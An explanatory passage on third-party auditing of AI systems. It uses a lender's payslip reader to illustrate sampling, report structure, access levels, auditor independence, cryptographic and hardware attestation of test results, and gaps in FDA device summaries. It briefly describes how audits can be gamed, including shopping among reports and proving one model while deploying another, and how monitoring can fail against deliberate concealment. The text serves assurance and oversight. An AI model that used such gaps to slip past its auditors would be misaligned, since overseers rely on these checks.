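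All these payslips are from the winter. For newer evidence, the auditor draws 400 uploads at random from May. The reader gets 381 right, or just over 95%, with a confidence interval of 93.2% to 97.3%. This result is consistent with the claim but doesn't confirm it. If the true accuracy is 96%, she would need about 1,500 payslips to confirm the claim without relying on the March test.

Last, she looks for counter-evidence. According to the lender's record, clerks read all handwritten payslips because the reader is less accurate on them. But a clerk tells her that on busy days they accept the reader's figure. The log supports the clerk's account, since clerks had opened only 22 of the 60 handwritten payslips in the May sample. Handwritten payslips have also become more common, rising from 5% of the winter sample to 15% of the May sample.

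Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a standard structure for audit reports. They have the companies that build the most capable AI systems in mind, but the structure suits the lender too:

| Part | The auditor's entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | Payslip reader 2.4 with the lender's current instructions. Excludes the scoring model and any uploads that the input filter blocked |
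| Level of assurance | Limited. The auditor had no access to the language model and relied on the supplier's statement of its version |
| Conclusion | The March test supports the claim for uploads from January and February. The May sample is consistent with the claim but too small to confirm it |
| Reservation | Clerks do not read all handwritten payslips. In the May sample, they read 22 of 60 |
| Reasoning | Repeated draw of the test sample, 200 payslips rescored and resubmitted, 400 new payslips, interviews, upload log |
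| Recommendations | Make the software send every handwritten payslip to a clerk. Test 1,500 recent uploads by September |
| Conditions | Lapses if the lender changes its instructions or the supplier changes the model |

This finding is narrow, but the bank now knows that the lender made some loans based on handwritten payslips without anyone checking the income. It can ask the lender to recheck those loans before the bank buys them.

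### A certificate, a document review and a test

The bank could have asked for something cheaper than this audit, but it would have learned less about the reader.

| Check | What the auditor examines | What it supports | What it could miss at the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management-system certificate | Policies, responsibilities and samples of records | The lender has a procedure for testing new versions and follows it | A reader that gets only 70% of payslips right |
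| Review of documents | Test reports, logs and signatures | The documents are complete and unaltered, and their conclusions follow from their figures | Clerks who skip the handwritten payslips, if the review leaves out the upload log |
| Test of the system | The system's output on inputs that the auditor chose | The reader's accuracy on such inputs at that time | Whether anyone will test the next version |

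A certificate is only indirect evidence of the reader's accuracy. In the UK, UKAS, the national accreditation service, is developing accreditation for bodies that certify organizations against ISO/IEC 42001. UKAS would check that the certification body is competent, the certification body would check the lender's management system, and the lender would check the reader. If the lender's test is bad, the other two checks don't make the reader more accurate, even if they are done well.

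A test has the opposite weakness, because the bank can't learn from it what the lender will do next month. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines the two. Assessors interview everyone from an organization's leaders to the people the system affects, and collect data, code and models. They then grade the process and the outcome separately. For example, a team that carefully planned how a system would fit into people's work may get a high grade for process, but the system gets the lowest grade for outcome if the old way of working was better.

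Kim and colleagues tried their method on a document-tagging tool that a private company had already stopped using, and on a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They interviewed 11 people about the systems and asked six experts for their opinion of the method. The method revealed problems in both systems, but they describe the results as exploratory and do not claim to have shown that a better process leads to a better system. Nobody knows yet whether two teams of assessors would give the same system the same grade.

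### How access limits the conclusion

According to the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), auditors may need a system's requirements, its inputs and outputs, the algorithm and its parameters, records of monitoring and changes, and documents about how the organization manages the system. They often struggle to get these. Some companies worry about trade secrets or do not realize how risky their systems are. Others have never stored the information in a form they could share, or fear revealing more than the auditor needs.

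Each kind of access answers different questions:

| Access | What the auditor can find out | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Whether the reports are consistent with one another | Whether they match the system |
| Queries | How often the live system is right on inputs she chose | How it handles rare inputs that she didn't think of |
| Weights | Whether the model's hash is correct, and what its internal activity reveals | Whether the lender uses this copy for real applicants |
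| Staff | Whether people follow the written procedures | Anything that the people she interviews don't know or won't admit |

In the lender's case, the auditor would not have known from the documents or the queries where to look for the problem with handwritten payslips. She learned of it from a clerk and confirmed it in the log.

A report should make it obvious when an auditor did not get enough access. Kim and colleagues give every system one of four overall grades, including "Inadequate access to perform the evaluation". This prevents a company from refusing access and then advertising that the auditor found no problems. Brundage and colleagues are stricter and want auditors to hold a refusal against the company unless it has an adequate justification. Their rule seems right for information that the company has. If the lender refused to show its upload log, the bank should assume that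 the log contains something unwelcome. But the lender can't hand over the weights of a model it doesn't have, and in that case it is fairer for the report to simply state what is missing.

Brundage and colleagues also propose four levels of assurance, so that readers can see how much an audit of an AI developer can support:

| Level | Access and duration | Example of a conclusion | What it can miss | Estimated cost |
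|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Queries and a little internal information, for weeks or a few months | In three weeks, the auditors found no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Deeper access to the system, internal records and interviews, for months | The auditors reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas that the auditors did not sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
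| 3: high | Full access, including weights, for several years | The company has trained no undisclosed model above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous checks by independent teams, with unannounced inspections | The company keeps to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

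They recommend level 1 as a minimum for developers of the most capable models and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 they considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible. They also call the cost estimates very uncertain.

The levels apply to the lender's supplier more than to the lender. If the supplier has a level 1 report on its best-known model, the auditors will have taken many of the supplier's statements on trust, and their conclusion may be out of date within weeks. The lender may also be using a different model from the one audited, such as a cheaper version or one that the supplier adapted for lenders. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers run many models and versions at once, so an audit of the most visible one can miss a riskier one. The lender should therefore check which version and settings the report covers before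 relying on its conclusion.

### Who pays and who chooses the tests

In this example, the bank pays the auditor and wants to know about any problems before it buys the loans. More often, the audited company pays. The payment should not depend on the result, but Brundage and colleagues consider that rule insufficient because an auditor may still expect a favorable report to bring more work. They also want auditors to avoid depending on any one client. Under rules in other fields, a client often counts as too important once it provides 10% or 15% of an audit firm's annual fees. Staying below that share may be hard with so few leading AI developers to audit.

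A company can also get a favorable report without influencing the auditor. Suppose the payslip reader's true accuracy has fallen to 94%. An auditor who tests 400 payslips will still find an accuracy of 95% or better nearly one time in four. If the lender hires three auditors and shows the bank only the best report, the chance that this report gives 95% or better is more than half, even if all three auditors are honest and careful. The bank should therefore ask how many audits the lender commissioned, and it gets better evidence if it hires the auditor itself.

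The choice of tests matters as much as the payment. If the lender had limited the auditor to its own 2,000 payslips from the winter, she could have confirmed the 96% but would not have learned about the handwritten payslips in May. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own measures and criteria and to widen an audit if they find something unexpected. Companies should not keep the auditor's test questions or train on them. They should still be able to correct factual errors in a draft, and the report should record their objections and how the auditor dealt with them.

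An independent auditor can also be incompetent. DSIT counts more than 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market but calls the quality of their services unclear. Some organizations already certify people in AI assurance, but none of them has UKAS accreditation. In its roadmap, DSIT considers three remedies: professional certification or registration for individuals, a quality mark for particular methods such as a bias audit, and accreditation for firms. It chose to begin with the first because it considers the market too immature for the other two. Good practice in testing AI is still changing, so a quality mark could give the false impression that experts agree on it.

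In June 2026, the government launched its promised consortium to work on this with BCS, the UK's professional body for computing, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026). The plan may eventually help the bank choose a competent auditor, but it will not produce a certificate for the payslip reader, because the roadmap leaves out certification of AI products.

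### Proving a test result without revealing the model

Suppliers sometimes have good reasons to refuse access, such as preventing others from copying their models. The auditor also doesn't want the supplier to see her test payslips, because they contain personal data and would be useless as a test if the supplier trained on them. Two techniques can show that a particular model got a particular result on a particular test without revealing the model or the test.

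One is protected hardware, a part of a processor that encrypts its memory so that even the owner of the computer can't read or alter what happens inside. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use it like this:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test data and the program that scores the answers.
2. The hardware proves which software it is running by signing a hash of it with a key that nobody can extract.
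3. The supplier sends in its encrypted model, and the auditor sends in the encrypted test.
4. The hardware runs the test and signs a statement that links the result to the hashes of the model, the test data and the scoring program.
5. A public log stores the statement, where anyone can check it.

The other technique is a zero-knowledge proof, which uses mathematics instead of special hardware. Someone who has run a computation can prove that the result is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. Scaramuzza and colleagues apply this to a bank's credit-risk model. The bank publishes one hash of the model and another of a set of approved applications. Software rewrites the model as a long series of additions and multiplications, runs it on one of the applications and produces a small proof file. The auditor's software can check the proof months later without access to the model. If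 the bank had used a different model, it could not in practice have produced a valid proof.

Both groups measured the costs:

| | Zero-knowledge proof | Protected hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Small credit-scoring network with 7,800 parameters | Compressed version of Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters |
| Cost with the technique | 0.74 seconds to produce a proof for one application | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (pieces of text) |
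| Cost without it | About 7 millionths of a second to score one application | $2.61 on the same type of processor, $0.12 on a graphics processor |
| What the auditor has to trust | The cryptography, and for some methods the way someone generated its starting values | The maker of the hardware |

A proof takes about 110,000 times as long as the calculation itself, but this is practical for a small model. The lender's scoring model is of the same kind, and proving its results on 2,000 test applications would take about 25 minutes. Checking a proof takes 0.15 seconds. The largest model in the study, an image classifier with 3.5 million parameters, needed just under eight seconds per proof. The language model in the hardware test is more than 2,000 times larger, so protected hardware is the more realistic choice for the payslip reader. Schnabl and colleagues expect that graphics processors with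 the same protection could reduce the overhead to about five times.

A proof may cover a model that differs from the one the company uses. The zero-knowledge software rounds the model's numbers, which can change its output by up to 0.1%, so an applicant very close to the cutoff might get a different decision. The hardware prototype had too little memory for the full language model, so it used a compressed version. That version answered 51.4% of the questions in a general-knowledge test correctly, against 58.9% for the full model in a less restricted setup. The hardware can prove that the compressed version came from the full one, but not that the two behave alike.

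A dishonest lender could also produce valid proofs about an approved model and use a different one for its customers. Scaramuzza and colleagues call this the deployment integrity gap and suggest closing it with a further check on the running service. The design by Schnabl and colleagues includes such a check. The model keeps running on protected hardware after the test, and each answer comes with a signed statement that the tested model produced it.

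Neither technique can show that the test was good. A signature or a proof would be just as valid if the test used unusually clear scans, or if its scoring program counted blank answers as correct. Both research groups assume that someone competent has approved the test beforehand, and the value of the proof depends on that person's judgment. Keeping the test data secret increases this dependence, because other experts can't look at the payslips and object that they are too easy. The auditor should therefore examine or choose the test data herself, even if the supplier never lets her see the model.

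### What public summaries leave out

Most people who depend on an AI system can't hire an auditor and must rely on what its maker or a regulator publishes. In the United States, the FDA publishes a summary of the evidence for each medical device it clears. Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, collected 1,105 of these summaries, dated 2021 to 2025, for devices that use AI. They used software to search the summaries for words such as "robustness" and "bias", and seven researchers checked whether the passages it found contained real evidence. They excluded 586 summaries with no relevant evidence and analyzed the other 519.

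The published percentages are shares of the 519. The last column of the table gives shares of all 1,105, assuming the excluded summaries had nothing relevant.

| Evidence of | Summaries | Share of the 519 | Share of all 1,105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness, such as stable results with noisy data | 299 | 57.6% | 27.1% |
| Validation at several sites or on outside data | 174 | 33.5% | 15.7% |
| Usability | 136 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
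| Fairness | 130 | 25.0% | 11.8% |
| Traceability, such as the origin of the data or logs | 43 | 8.3% | 3.9% |
| Explainability | 18 | 3.5% | 1.6% |

A reader who sees only the 57.6% could conclude that most summaries contain evidence of robustness, when just over a quarter do. Even among the 519 summaries that remained after the exclusions, 128 had no evidence in any of the six categories. Including the excluded summaries, 714 of 1,105 (65%) had none.

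The researchers recorded only whether a summary had evidence, not how good it was. For example, they counted a picture highlighting the parts of a scan that influenced the software as evidence of explainability. Some methods for making such pictures fail the randomization test, so fewer than 18 devices may have a faithful explanation.

The number could also be higher because manufacturers send the FDA confidential material that the public summaries leave out. Salih and colleagues caution that missing evidence in a summary does not prove that a device falls short. Their results therefore show that a doctor or hospital usually can't check these properties from the summary, but not that the FDA cleared devices on thin evidence. The summaries did not clearly improve in this respect over the five years. The share of analyzed summaries with fairness evidence rose from 12.8% in 2021 to 33.5% in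 2025, but the share with usability evidence fell from 36.2% to 16.2%.

Makers of medical AI also disclose little about the people in their test data. Salih and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Muralidharan and colleagues of 692 FDA-cleared devices. Only 3.6% of the validation datasets came with information on race or ethnicity. 81.6% of the reports left out the patients' ages, and 99.1% left out their social and economic circumstances. So a hospital with mostly elderly patients usually can't tell from the report whether the maker tested the device on people of that age. It has to ask the maker for the full test report, or run the device silently on its own patients before doctors rely on it.
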